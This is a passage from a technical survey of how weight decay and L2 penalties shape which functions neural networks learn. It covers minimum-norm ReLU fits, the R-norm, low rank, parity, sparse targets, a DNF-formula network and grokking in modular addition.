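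Several fits may share the lowest penalty but differ between the data points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the slope has to rise from 0 to 2, so every fit has a penalty of at least 2. The three fits below all reach that minimum. They equal 0 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 2x − 3 from x = 2 onwards, but differ between x = 1 and x = 2.

| Path between x = 1 and x = 2 | Value at x = 1.5 | Cost | Cost with thresholds penalised |
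|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, with bends at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Parabola (x − 1)² | 0.25 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Flat up to 1.5, then a slope of 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.61 |

A single hidden unit can compute the third fit, but the ordinary L2 penalty does not favour it over the others. According to Hanin, if the data bend the same way at two neighbouring points, the function between them can bend gradually or abruptly without increasing the penalty, but if the data bend in opposite directions, the function between them must be straight. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a very small penalty. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions.

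Penalising the thresholds as well can break the tie. A unit that bends at x = τ has b = −wτ, so including b in its length multiplies the cost by √(1 + τ²). With a free linear unit, the total becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

as Boursier and Flammarion (2023) show in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. The factor √(1 + x²) curves upwards, so one bend costs less than two bends on either side of it with the same total change of slope. This makes the third fit in the table the cheapest of the three. They prove that the minimum-norm solution is now unique and, under certain conditions on the data, has as few bends as any exact fit. Whether to penalise thresholds may seem a minor detail, but in this setting it determines whether the penalty favours the function with the fewest units.

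The error of a minimum-norm solution depends on how dense the data are. If the target's slope never exceeds S and there are n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, Hanin's bound on the error is 2S/n. A sawtooth with slopes of ±100 is therefore reproduced to within 0.2 from 1,000 points, but with 20 points the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful. The bound applies to solutions that fit the data exactly. A sawtooth with m turns and slopes of ±s has a penalty of 2sm, so when the penalty is weighted more heavily, a function without the teeth can have a lower total loss despite its training error. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent with a gradually vanishing penalty reaches a minimum-norm solution.

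### Many inputs: the R-norm

With d inputs, a ReLU unit bends along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The R-norm of a function is the smallest possible value of Σ |aₖ| among networks that represent it, where every wₖ has length 1. These networks can have any number of hidden units, even infinitely many, and a linear unit that is not counted in the sum. The R-norm therefore extends the total change of slope to functions of many inputs.

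Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, find a formula for it. For a sufficiently smooth function, the calculation has three steps:

1. Integrate the function over every hyperplane. This is the Radon transform, which is also used in medical scanning.
2. Differentiate the result d + 1 times as the hyperplane slides along its perpendicular.
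3. Add up the absolute values over all positions and directions.

The result equals the R-norm up to a constant factor. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point and d + 1 is 2, so we get the second derivative again.

A ridge function varies in only one direction, so we can write it as φ(v·x) with v of length 1. Its R-norm is the total change of slope of φ. The R-norm of a round bump with a fixed height and radius ε grows like 1/ε.

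Some simple functions have an infinite R-norm, such as the two-dimensional function max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), whose graph is a pyramid on flat ground. The pyramid's edges have finite length, but each ReLU unit makes a crease along an infinite line. A network with one hidden layer can approximate the pyramid, but only with weights that grow without limit as the approximation improves. A network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly with small weights, because the first layer can compute |x₁| and |x₂|. The functions that an L2 penalty favours therefore depend on the architecture.

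### Extra layers and low rank

In *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, Ongie and Willett (2022) isolate the effect of depth by replacing the first weight matrix W with a product of m matrices, with no activation functions between them. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, so any change in which one it learns comes from the penalty.

The balancing argument extends to this case. The cheapest way to write a positive number s as a product of m weights is to make each weight s^(1/m), which costs m·s^(2/m). For a matrix, the same formula applies to each singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along different perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. The cheapest way to write W as a product of m matrices costs

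m Σ σᵢ^(2/m)

where σᵢ are the singular values of W. The table compares a matrix that stretches one direction by 5 with one that stretches two directions by 3.

| Number of matrices, m | Singular values 5 and 0 | Singular values 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The second option has the smaller penalty when there is only one matrix, but with two or more the first does, because its rank is lower. As the number of matrices m grows, the penalty per matrix approaches the rank.

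The penalty also counts the output weights, so the solution with the lowest rank does not always have the smallest penalty. Ongie and Willett give an example in which the data lie on two rays from a common point. When the angle between the rays is 99°, adding one linear layer changes the solution with the smallest penalty to one whose units all point along a single line. At 94°, even with the extra layer, that solution has a larger penalty than the one that was best without it. For functions of one input, extra linear layers do not change which fits have the smallest penalty.

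*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) studies networks with ReLUs in every hidden layer. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be computed by reducing the input to k numbers and then calculating the output from those numbers alone. A deep network can reduce the input in its early layers, copy the k numbers through the middle layers and calculate the output at the end. Each layer that copies the k numbers adds k to the penalty, so the total for L layers is about kL plus a constant. Jacot proves that as L grows, the smallest possible penalty per layer approaches a value no greater than the bottleneck rank, and conjectures that the two are equal.

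A network that is too deep can learn a function of lower rank than its target. It can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two of them coincide and then joining the points. This fit has rank 1 because it passes through a single number, but it may be very jagged, which makes the constant term in its penalty large. Suppose that, in a network with L layers, a target of rank 2 has a penalty of 2L + 10 and a jagged fit of rank 1 has a penalty of L + 110. The jagged fit then has the smaller penalty only when the network has more than 100 layers. Jacot shows that for targets of higher rank, the constant for a rank-1 fit grows without limit as more data are added, which suggests that there is a range of depths at which minimising the penalty gives the correct rank.

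Experiments support the link between weight decay and low rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained an 18-layer image network with different amounts of weight decay. The layers needed weight decay to take on a low-rank structure matched to the task, but too much of it hindered learning. The theory is less complete, and the survey *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that proofs connecting weight decay to low rank cover idealised settings.

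Low rank may also make a minimum-norm solution less sensitive to changes in its training data. El Harzli, Nam and Kuzborskij (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, prove this stability for a deep ReLU network that contains a stable smaller network followed by a low-rank layer. Stability is not guaranteed if that layer is not low-rank.

### The cheapest way to fit parity

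The usual hand-built network for the parity of d bits is a ridge function, a zigzag in the sum of the bits. With bits written as ±1, the output switches between −1 and 1 each time the sum changes by 2. In a direction of length 1, these points are 2/√d apart, so the slopes are ±√d and each turn changes the slope by 2√d. With d − 1 turns, the R-norm is

2√d (d − 1)

or 1,980 for 100 bits.

*Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2023) shows that functions of many directions can fit parity with a smaller R-norm than the zigzag. Suppose d is even and w is a list of d signs. A narrow triangular bump in the direction w can equal the parity whenever w·x = 0 and be zero on every other input. The bump has only three bends, so its R-norm is 4√d, which is 40 for 100 bits. With 100 bits, each input satisfies w·x = 0 for about 8%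 of all possible w. The average of the bumps over every w is therefore about 0.08 times the parity on every input, and dividing by that fraction gives parity exactly. The total R-norm is at most about 40/0.08 = 500, roughly a quarter of the zigzag's.

They prove that this difference grows with d. Every ridge function that stays within ½ of parity on all inputs has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2). The average of bumps has an R-norm of order d, which is the best possible order. For large d, the minimum-norm solution is therefore never a ridge function. The exact average uses bumps in exponentially many directions, but a random sample of about d^(3/2) units, ignoring constants, approximates it with a similar R-norm. Similar results hold for some periodic functions of a weighted sum.

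On the full truth table, this affects only how the network computes parity, since the zigzag and the average of bumps give the same answers. With fewer examples, the penalty can favour a wrong function. A network can fit n random examples with small, separate caps around the data points, with a total R-norm of at most 4n√(ln d)/d. Any function that does noticeably better than always answering 0 needs an R-norm of order d. If n is much smaller than d²/√(log d), the caps have a smaller R-norm than any such function. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ½, every minimum-norm solution then has a mean squared error over all inputs close to 1, the error of a network that always answers 0.

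Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than d examples to identify the parity. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that about d³ examples are enough for minimum-norm solutions if their outputs are limited to between −1 and 1. The exact number needed, between d² and d³, is not known. With too few examples, even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong function, because that function has the smallest weights, so this failure is separate from the problem of uninformative gradients.

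Extra depth does not clearly solve the problem. Parity has a bottleneck rank of 1, the lowest possible for a non-constant function, but any other labelling of a finite set of inputs can also be computed through a single number. In the limit of infinite depth, rank alone therefore gives no reason to choose parity.

### Copying one input out of many

An L2 penalty can also make a much simpler target harder to learn, such as a copy of one input. In *The limits of squared Euclidean distance regularization* (2014), Dereziński and Warmuth use n inputs with random values of ±1. The label always equals one of these inputs, but the learner is not told which. Each example rules out about half of the wrong inputs, so with 100 inputs, ten examples are usually enough to find the right one.

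When gradient descent trains a single linear unit, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the weight vector is therefore always a linear combination of the training inputs. This remains true with weight decay, which only shrinks the vector.

A small example shows the effect. The label is the second input, and the first three rows are the training data.

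| Input | Label | Gradient descent | Smallest L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1), unseen | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Gradient descent converges to the weights (¼, ¾, −¼, ¼), whose squares add up to 0.75. The squares of the correct weights, (0, 1, 0, 0), add up to 1, so an L2 penalty favours the wrong weights. The absolute values add up to 1.5 for the wrong weights and 1 for the correct ones, so an L1 penalty favours the correct ones.

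The prediction for the fourth row is 0 because that row is at right angles to the other three. Larger tables of ±1 entries whose rows are all at right angles to each other are called Hadamard matrices, and they exist for many sizes. After k of n examples, the average squared error over the whole table is at least 1 − k/n, so it is still at least ½ after half the examples. Dereziński and Warmuth extend this earlier result to random ±1 inputs and the usual classification losses, averaging over all n possible targets. The number of examples needed still grows in proportion to n, even if a fixed set of features replaces the raw inputs. They conjecture that neural networks trained with gradient descent and weight decay have the same limitation.

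Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, essentially proved the conjecture for networks with a fully connected first layer. Their argument starts from the product w·x that each hidden unit receives, which stays the same if w and x are rotated together. When all the training inputs are rotated, the gradients for the first layer rotate with them. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, as with Gaussian weights of equal variance, the network is just as likely to make any given prediction on the rotated data as on the original data.

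A suitable rotation turns the rows of a Hadamard matrix into inputs with a single nonzero entry, in a different position for each row. The weights for an unseen row's position then receive no training signal, like the weights from the last digit in Marcus's test. Warmuth and colleagues also flip the signs of randomly chosen rows and their labels, so that the rule can't be inferred from the labels alone. The best possible prediction for an unseen row is then 0.

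Weight decay does not affect this argument, because rotation leaves the L2 norm unchanged. But rotation can change the L1 norm. For example, rotating (0, 1) by 45° gives a vector with two entries of size 0.71, which raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. An L1 penalty can therefore favour targets that use few of the original inputs. Adam also treats each weight separately, so the proof does not cover it.

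This is compatible with the earlier result that an L2 penalty acts as an L1 penalty on units. The path norm measures each unit's input weights by their length ‖w‖, which does not change under rotation. The penalty can reduce the number of units, but it does not favour units that depend on only a few inputs.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect as an L1 penalty. Warmuth and colleagues describe a "spindly" linear network, in which each input reaches the output through its own chain of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, giving an effective weight of wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The larger uᵢ and vᵢ are, the faster gradient descent changes their product, so useful weights grow quickly while the rest stay small. With d inputs and k examples, the expected squared error is about (log d)/k. For 1,000 inputs and 500 examples, that is about 0.014, ignoring constants, compared with at least about 0.5 for a fully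 connected first layer. This result needs no explicit penalty, but by the balancing argument, adding an L2 penalty on uᵢ and vᵢ is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty on wᵢ.

The difference can remain even when there are more examples than inputs. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies labels drawn at random from probabilities that depend on only s of the d inputs. With n examples, any method unaffected by rotation has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, while gradient descent on a spindly network achieves about s(log d)/n. Methods unaffected by rotation can also recover the target when trained on the exact probabilities instead of random labels.

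Real inputs are not equally spread in all directions, so rotation might matter less in practice. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A fully connected network and its spindly version both reached 85% accuracy on the original images. With as many random pixels added as there were real ones, the fully connected network had more trouble ignoring the random pixels than the spindly one.

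### A target that the L2 penalty helps to learn

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, construct a task in which an L2 penalty provably reduces the number of examples needed. Only the first two of d inputs matter. For a positive label, they are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and for a negative label, (0, 1) or (0, −1). The other d − 2 inputs are random values of ±1. This is XOR rotated by 45°, with many irrelevant inputs added. Four ReLU units are enough to compute

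|x₁| − |x₂|

which is 1 for positive labels and −1 for negative ones. The path norm of this solution is 4, however many irrelevant inputs there are.

They compare the best penalised network with its fixed-kernel approximation, in which the weights hardly move. After n examples, the penalised network's error rate is at most of order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough to make it small. The fixed-kernel model's error rate stays above a positive constant when n is far smaller than d².

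The difference arises because only the penalised network can change its hidden units, which lets it put all its weight on the four useful ones. The fixed-kernel model has to combine random features, most of which also respond to the irrelevant inputs. It would need a very large norm to concentrate on the useful directions, so with limited data it fits the noise instead.

This does not contradict the rotation argument, since the penalised network still needs more examples as irrelevant inputs are added. It also does not show that an L2 penalty helps with parity in general. The path norm of the target here stays at 4 as d grows, whereas the lowest-norm representation of full parity has an R-norm of order d.

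The guarantee applies to the best possible weights for a very weak penalty. Wei and colleagues prove that a form of gradient descent with added noise finds near-optimal weights in polynomial time, but only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. For ordinary networks, they offer simulations. In one, they used a random network with ten hidden units to label 200 training examples, each with 20 inputs. They then trained new networks on these examples from large random starting weights, with and without an L2 penalty, repeating this 20 times. The networks fitted the training data within 50 steps, but training continued for 20,000. The penalised networks moved further from their starting weights and were more accurate on new data. Few hidden units in the other networks changed which examples they responded to, so those networks behaved much like the fixed-kernel model.

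## Weight decay in a network that is equivalent to a logical formula

In an ordinary ReLU network, it is hard to work out which function has the smallest weights. For parity on many bits, that function is closer to an average of bumps in many directions than to anything a person would recognise as the rule. Mingard, Seier and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (2025) by using a network in which every setting of the weights corresponds to a logical formula, so the weight norm depends on the formula's length. Mingard's Oxford thesis describes the network and its experiments in detail.

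### Hidden units that act as AND clauses

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each hidden unit represents one AND clause. The unit's weight from an input bit is 1 if the clause requires that bit to be 1, −1 if the clause requires it to be 0, and 0 if the clause ignores it. Training cannot adjust the threshold separately, because a unit with p weights equal to 1 always adds the constant 1 − p to its weighted sum.

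If an input violates v of the clause's requirements, the weighted sum is p − v. Adding the constant gives

(p − v) + (1 − p) = 1 − v

so the ReLU outputs 1 when the input meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds up the hidden units and answers 1 if the total is above zero, which makes it an OR of the clauses. A separate switch can negate the final answer.

For two-bit XOR, the formula is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). The first clause gives the weights (1, −1) and the second gives (−1, 1). Each clause has one weight equal to 1, so both constants are zero.

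| x₁ | x₂ | First unit: max(0, x₁ − x₂) | Second unit: max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the same two hidden units as in Frankle and Carbin's XOR network. The first layer has four nonzero weights, and the formula has four literals.

### Why the smallest norm equals the DNF length

Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, so its square is 0 or 1. The sum of squares is therefore the number of nonzero weights, which is the number of literals in the formula. Many networks can compute the same function. For example, a third hidden unit that repeats one of the XOR clauses changes no answers but raises the sum from 4 to 6. Since every formula has a matching network and every network a matching formula, apart from the order of the clauses, the smallest sum for a function f is its DNF length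 K(f):

K(f) = min ‖W₁‖², over all networks that compute f

Here W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. The full penalty also counts one output weight per clause, which makes it 6 for XOR.

An L1 penalty would give the same total as an L2 penalty, because |w| = w² when w is −1, 0 or 1. In the formula network, each input that a clause uses adds 1 to the L2 penalty, so the penalty favours hidden units that use few inputs, which it does not do in an ordinary network.

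Mingard and colleagues showed in 2019 that 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units are enough to represent any function of n bits. Any function has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ones or at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ zeros among its outputs, so the network can use one clause for each input that produces the rarer output and negate the result if necessary. This bound is 64 units for seven bits and more than 10¹⁴ for 50 bits.

### How weight decay changes the probability of a function

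Gradient descent cannot train weights that have only three possible values. Mingard instead used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard method for drawing samples from a chosen probability distribution. At each step it proposes a change to one weight and accepts the change with probability

min(1, exp(−κΔL − λΔN))

where ΔL is the change in training error and ΔN is the change in the number of nonzero weights. The number κ controls how strongly the sampler avoids errors, and λ is the strength of weight decay. If the sampler runs for long enough, it visits each network with a probability proportional to exp(−κL − λN). Mingard set κ to 1,000, so that networks with training errors became very unlikely.

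Among the networks that fit the training data S, each one then has a probability proportional to e^(−λN). The probability of a function f is the sum over all the networks θ that compute it:

P_λ(f | S) ∝ Σ e^(−λN(θ))

Without weight decay, λ = 0 and the sum simply counts those networks, which gives the random-sampling probability P₀(f | S). To simplify the sum for other values of λ, Mingard assumes that the networks with the fewest nonzero weights dominate it, and that the output weights add little to N. Replacing N with K(f) gives

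P_λ(f | S) ≈ e^(−λK(f)) · P₀(f | S) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Weight decay thus multiplies the probability of each function by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its DNF length. If two functions fit the data and one needs ten more literals, weight decay lowers its probability relative to the other by a factor of e^(10λ).

### Parities on seven-bit inputs

Mingard tested this on seven-bit functions, using 128 hidden units, twice as many as necessary, and λ = 0 or λ = 0.01. The training sets contained 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 possible inputs, chosen at random, and the rest formed the test set. Each result is an average over ten training sets.

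For comparison, an exhaustive search found the shortest formula that agreed with the training data. This formula's accuracy is the upper bound on what a learner can gain by always choosing the smallest norm.

The main targets were parities of k of the seven bits. The table lists the formula each parity needs and the factor from the derivation. The last column gives the share, 2ᵏ⁻¹/3ᵏ, of all possible clauses that can be added to the formula without changing the function.

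| k | Clauses | DNF length K | e^(−0.01K) | Clauses that do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 22% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.73 | 10% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 6 | 32 | 192 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 7 | 64 | 448 | 0.01 | 3% |

The last column helps explain why parities are so rare among random networks, even compared with other functions of the same DNF length. In a random network, the spare hidden units also encode clauses, and a single harmful clause changes the function.

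Without weight decay, the sampler eventually learned the parities up to k = 4, but its networks had many nonzero weights, almost regardless of k. With weight decay (λ = 0.01), test accuracy improved for every k up to 4 and came close to that of the exhaustive search. For k = 1, it reached 100% with 64 examples. On 4-parity, a run without weight decay reached 89% test accuracy with a fairly sparse first layer. A run with weight decay reached 100%, and its weights exactly matched the shortest formula, which has eight clauses of four literals each.

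Even with weight decay, the sampler did no better than chance on the longer parities (k = 6 and 7), however many examples it had. According to Mingard, this is because these functions have too little probability to begin with, and their shortest formulas are so long that the penalty gives them no useful advantage.

Mingard also used a greedy search that tries every change to a single weight and keeps the changes that most improve accuracy on a batch of examples. With weight decay, it chooses the change with the lowest norm 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the best changes. The search's results closely resembled the sampler's. Weight decay also helped on functions with few ones and on functions whose truth tables repeat a short pattern, especially with few training examples.

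The approximate formula predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. For 4-parity, eight hidden units are enough, which leaves 120 spare. A spare unit can hold a harmless clause in 216 ways but can be blank in only one. With λ = 0.01, each nonzero weight lowers a network's probability by only 1%, so a spare unit is about 200 times more likely to hold a harmless clause than to be blank. The derivation assumes that the networks with the fewest weights dominate the sum, but here they do not. A sampler that had fully settled into the stated distribution would almost never produce the bare eight-clause formula that Mingard observed. The result is good evidence that weight decay can lead this network to the shortest formula, but the factor e^(−λK) does not explain the result at this value of λ.

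### Why more examples of 7-parity lower the accuracy

On 7-parity, test accuracy fell as the training set grew. Mingard explains this with a four-bit example. Listed in binary order, the outputs of 4-parity are

0110 1001 1001 0110

If the training data contain only the first four outputs, 0110, the shortest formula that fits them is the parity of the last two bits. This formula repeats 0110 throughout and gets four of the other 12 outputs right. If the training data contain the first eight outputs, the shortest formula is the parity of the last three bits. It repeats 0110 1001 and gets all eight remaining outputs wrong.

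These training inputs are consecutive, but a similar problem arises with random inputs, which the experiments used. In full parity, flipping any bit changes the label. A formula becomes shorter when a clause ignores a bit, but the clause then gives the same answer to two inputs that differ only in that bit. If one of them is in the training data and the other is not, the shorter clause fits the data and gets the unseen input wrong. On average, the number of training examples that differ from an unseen seven-bit input in only one bit is less than one when there are 16 examples, but more than five when there are 96.

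In the extreme case, the training data contains 127 of the 128 inputs, and the shortest formula that fits them is wrong on the missing one. If the missing input's correct label is 0, all seven of its neighbours have the label 1, and each neighbour's clause can drop one literal if the formula also labels the missing input 1. The resulting formula has 441 literals, while the correct one has 448. If the correct label is 1, leaving out the missing input's own clause also saves seven literals.

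XOR is the two-bit version of this. If the input (1, 1) is missing from the training data, the shortest formula that fits the other three inputs is x₁ OR x₂, which has two literals instead of XOR's four. The stuck XOR networks also computed this function, although they were trained on all four inputs.

A parity of four bits out of seven does not depend on the other three bits, so each pattern of the four relevant bits appears in eight inputs, all with the same label. About 95% of random training sets of 64 inputs contain at least one example of every pattern. In 7-parity, by contrast, each pattern appears in only one input, so no other input gives the same evidence about its label.

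A preference for short formulas causes this failure, and stronger weight decay reinforces that preference. Uninformative gradients are not the cause, since neither the sampler nor the exhaustive search uses gradients.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

Mingard repeated the experiments on ordinary ReLU networks of the same width, with continuous weights and trained with stochastic gradient descent. The results were similar, except that the ordinary networks had less trouble with parities of many bits. Mingard attributes this difference to the ordinary networks' slightly weaker bias towards simple functions.

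The free thresholds offer a more specific explanation. In the formula network, each hidden unit detects one pattern of bits, so 7-parity needs 64 units. If the thresholds can vary, units can respond to the number of ones, and Shoshani and Shamir's construction computes 7-parity with eight units. The penalties also grow at very different rates. From 7 bits to 14, the DNF length of full parity rises from 448 to 114,688, whereas the R-norm of the zigzag solution, which Ardeshir and colleagues improved on, rises from about 32 to 97. The very large penalty on parity therefore results from making the network match DNF formulas.

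The formula network also depends strongly on width, in a way that ordinary networks do not. Each additional random clause can make the formula true on more inputs but never on fewer, so a very wide random network almost always computes a constant. With seven bits and 128 hidden units, this already happens in more than 90% of random draws.

In other architectures, the size of the weights is related to different measures of simplicity. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a weighted sum of the absolute weights in a ReLU network with residual connections to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates a function. Minimising this sum guarantees a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest possible size. The weighting depends on how strongly each connection affects the output, so the result does not cover ordinary weight decay.

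Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible penalty approaches

K / log₂ K

as K grows, measured in units of the penalty on one weight of the smallest nonzero size. A program of a million bits thus corresponds to roughly 50,000 such weights. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight also stores information.

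Full parity needs a very long DNF formula but only a small circuit and a short program. Weight decay could therefore penalise parity heavily in one architecture and hardly at all in another.

Musat's theorem describes the best possible weights but does not show that training finds them. It also does not extend easily to random weights. If the weights of ever larger looped transformers are drawn independently from the same distribution, either networks with a small norm almost never occur or almost all the networks produce no output. The smallest network that computes a function may therefore be a poor guide to how often random sampling finds that function. Mingard's derivation has the same weakness when λ is small.

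## Memorising the data or computing the rule: when weight decay decides

In Mingard's formula network, weight decay helped select one formula among many that fitted the training data. Ordinary networks trained on modular addition can also fit their training data in different ways, either by storing the answer to every example or by computing the sum. Both solutions often appear in the same training run, one after the other, so researchers can study what causes the change.

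### A delayed jump in test accuracy

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, there are 97² = 9,409 pairs. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. In 2022, Power and co-workers reported that small transformers quickly fitted the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs until much later in training, when they got almost all of them right. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

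In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 20% of the pairs. It got every training pair right by step 1,000 but did not reach 99% on unseen pairs until step 33,000. In between, its test accuracy stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps. Random guessing would give 1%, although they call the 20% close to chance. The network first adds a learned vector for a to a learned vector for b, so it always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. About a fifth of the unseen pairs appear in the training data in reverse order, which probably accounts for the 20%.

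The delay varies widely even when the settings stay the same. Of five networks trained from different random starts, four generalised after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth did not generalise within the time allowed.

### A lookup table and a rule

A network can fit the training pairs with a lookup table, in which each hidden unit detects one pair and raises the score of that pair's answer. The table has no entry for an unseen pair.

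Nanda and co-workers examined the weights of a transformer that had generalised, and in 2023 they described a different procedure:

1. The network turns each number into angles, 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, for a few whole-number frequencies k. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It adds the angles using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. If the sum exceeds p, the angle has simply gone round the circle an extra k times, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder.
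3. It scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the chosen frequencies.

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder, which is 2 for 5 + 4 modulo 7. With k = 1 alone, c = 2 scores 1, while c = 1 and c = 3 each score 0.62. When the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 are added, c = 2 scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5.

This is called the Fourier solution, and trained networks follow it only approximately. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) fitted such a formula to the scores of networks that had learned addition modulo 31. The formula explained 57% of the variation in the scores, but on its own it classified every unseen pair correctly. Keeping only the eight strongest of the 15 possible frequencies in the first layer left test accuracy at 97%, while removing those eight reduced it to 6%.

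### Why the rule can need smaller weights

In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Varma and co-workers proposed an explanation for the delay. Under the usual classification loss, a network can always reduce the loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. A solution is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with a smaller weight norm. They assume that the rule is more efficient than the table, but that training builds the table faster. Once the table fits the data, the network can gradually use the rule instead of the table to produce its scores, which keeps its answers on the training pairs the same while its weights get smaller.

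Test accuracy can jump even if this shift is gradual. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network gets an unseen pair right only once the correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Many pairs may reach that point at about the same time.

A small example shows the difference in norm. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, constructs exact versions of both solutions for a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input. In this network, a hidden unit contributes to the answer through a product of three weights: one for a, one for b and one for the output. Suppose that q units together have to produce an effect of 1, and that every weight has size s. Then qs³ = 1, and the sum of squared weights is

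3qs² = 3q^(1/3)

Spreading the computation over more units therefore raises the penalty. For p = 23, the target has 22 Fourier components, so the total is 22 times this amount.

| Solution | Hidden units | Units sharing each component | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for all 529 pairs | 529 | 529 | 534 |
| Fourier solution | 66 | 6 | 120 |

Both solutions give the right answer for every pair, but the table's penalty is more than four times as large.

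The rule needs the same weights however many training pairs there are, but the table needs an entry for each pair, so having fewer pairs favours the table. In this example, each entry adds about 1 to the penalty. If the table's penalty shrinks in proportion to its size, it falls below the rule's when there are fewer than about 119 pairs, or 22% of the total. This estimate is rough because the entries of an incomplete table interfere with one another in ways that cancel out in the full table. Minimum-norm solutions for parity also memorise when there are too few examples.

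### The critical data size

Varma and co-workers therefore predicted a critical data size below which weight decay favours memorising. They took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on smaller datasets. Test accuracy fell, an effect they called ungrokking. Near the critical size, some networks improved after a delay but reached only moderate accuracy. The critical size hardly changed with the strength of the decay. Their account predicts this because stronger decay raises the penalties on the memorising and generalising solutions by the same factor.

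The critical size is harder to determine. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put it at about 25% of the pairs for one-layer transformers that add or subtract. With 20% of the pairs, their networks did not generalise within 30,000 iterations. Yet all five of Manir and Rupa's one-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the pairs, and each needed more than 30,000 steps. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the apparent threshold may partly depend on when training stopped.

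### How much weight decay is enough

Sager and colleagues varied only the strength λ of the L2 penalty. They used Adam to train networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on 60% of the pairs modulo 31. For each value of λ, they did five runs of 15,000 passes through the data. Without a penalty, all five networks fitted the training pairs but none generalised. With λ between 0.0001 and 0.003, all the networks generalised, reaching about 99% accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the networks could not fit the training data.

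The networks without a penalty got 0% of unseen pairs right, compared with about 3% for guessing. Any training pair that shares one number with an unseen pair has a different answer, so relying on similar examples leads to mistakes. Full parity causes the same problem.

The table compares this sweep with three others.

| Experiment | Memorises only | Generalises | Fails to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
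| Sager and colleagues, Adam with L2 | 0 | 0.0001 to 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Sager and colleagues, AdamW | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 | not tested above 1 |
| Manir and Rupa, SGD with momentum | 0.00001 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.002 and above |
| Manir and Rupa, transformer with AdamW | 0.01 | 0.1 to 5 | none up to 5 |

With SGD, one run in three generalised at λ = 0.00005. Doubling the best value of λ stopped the network from fitting its training data, so there was little room to increase it.

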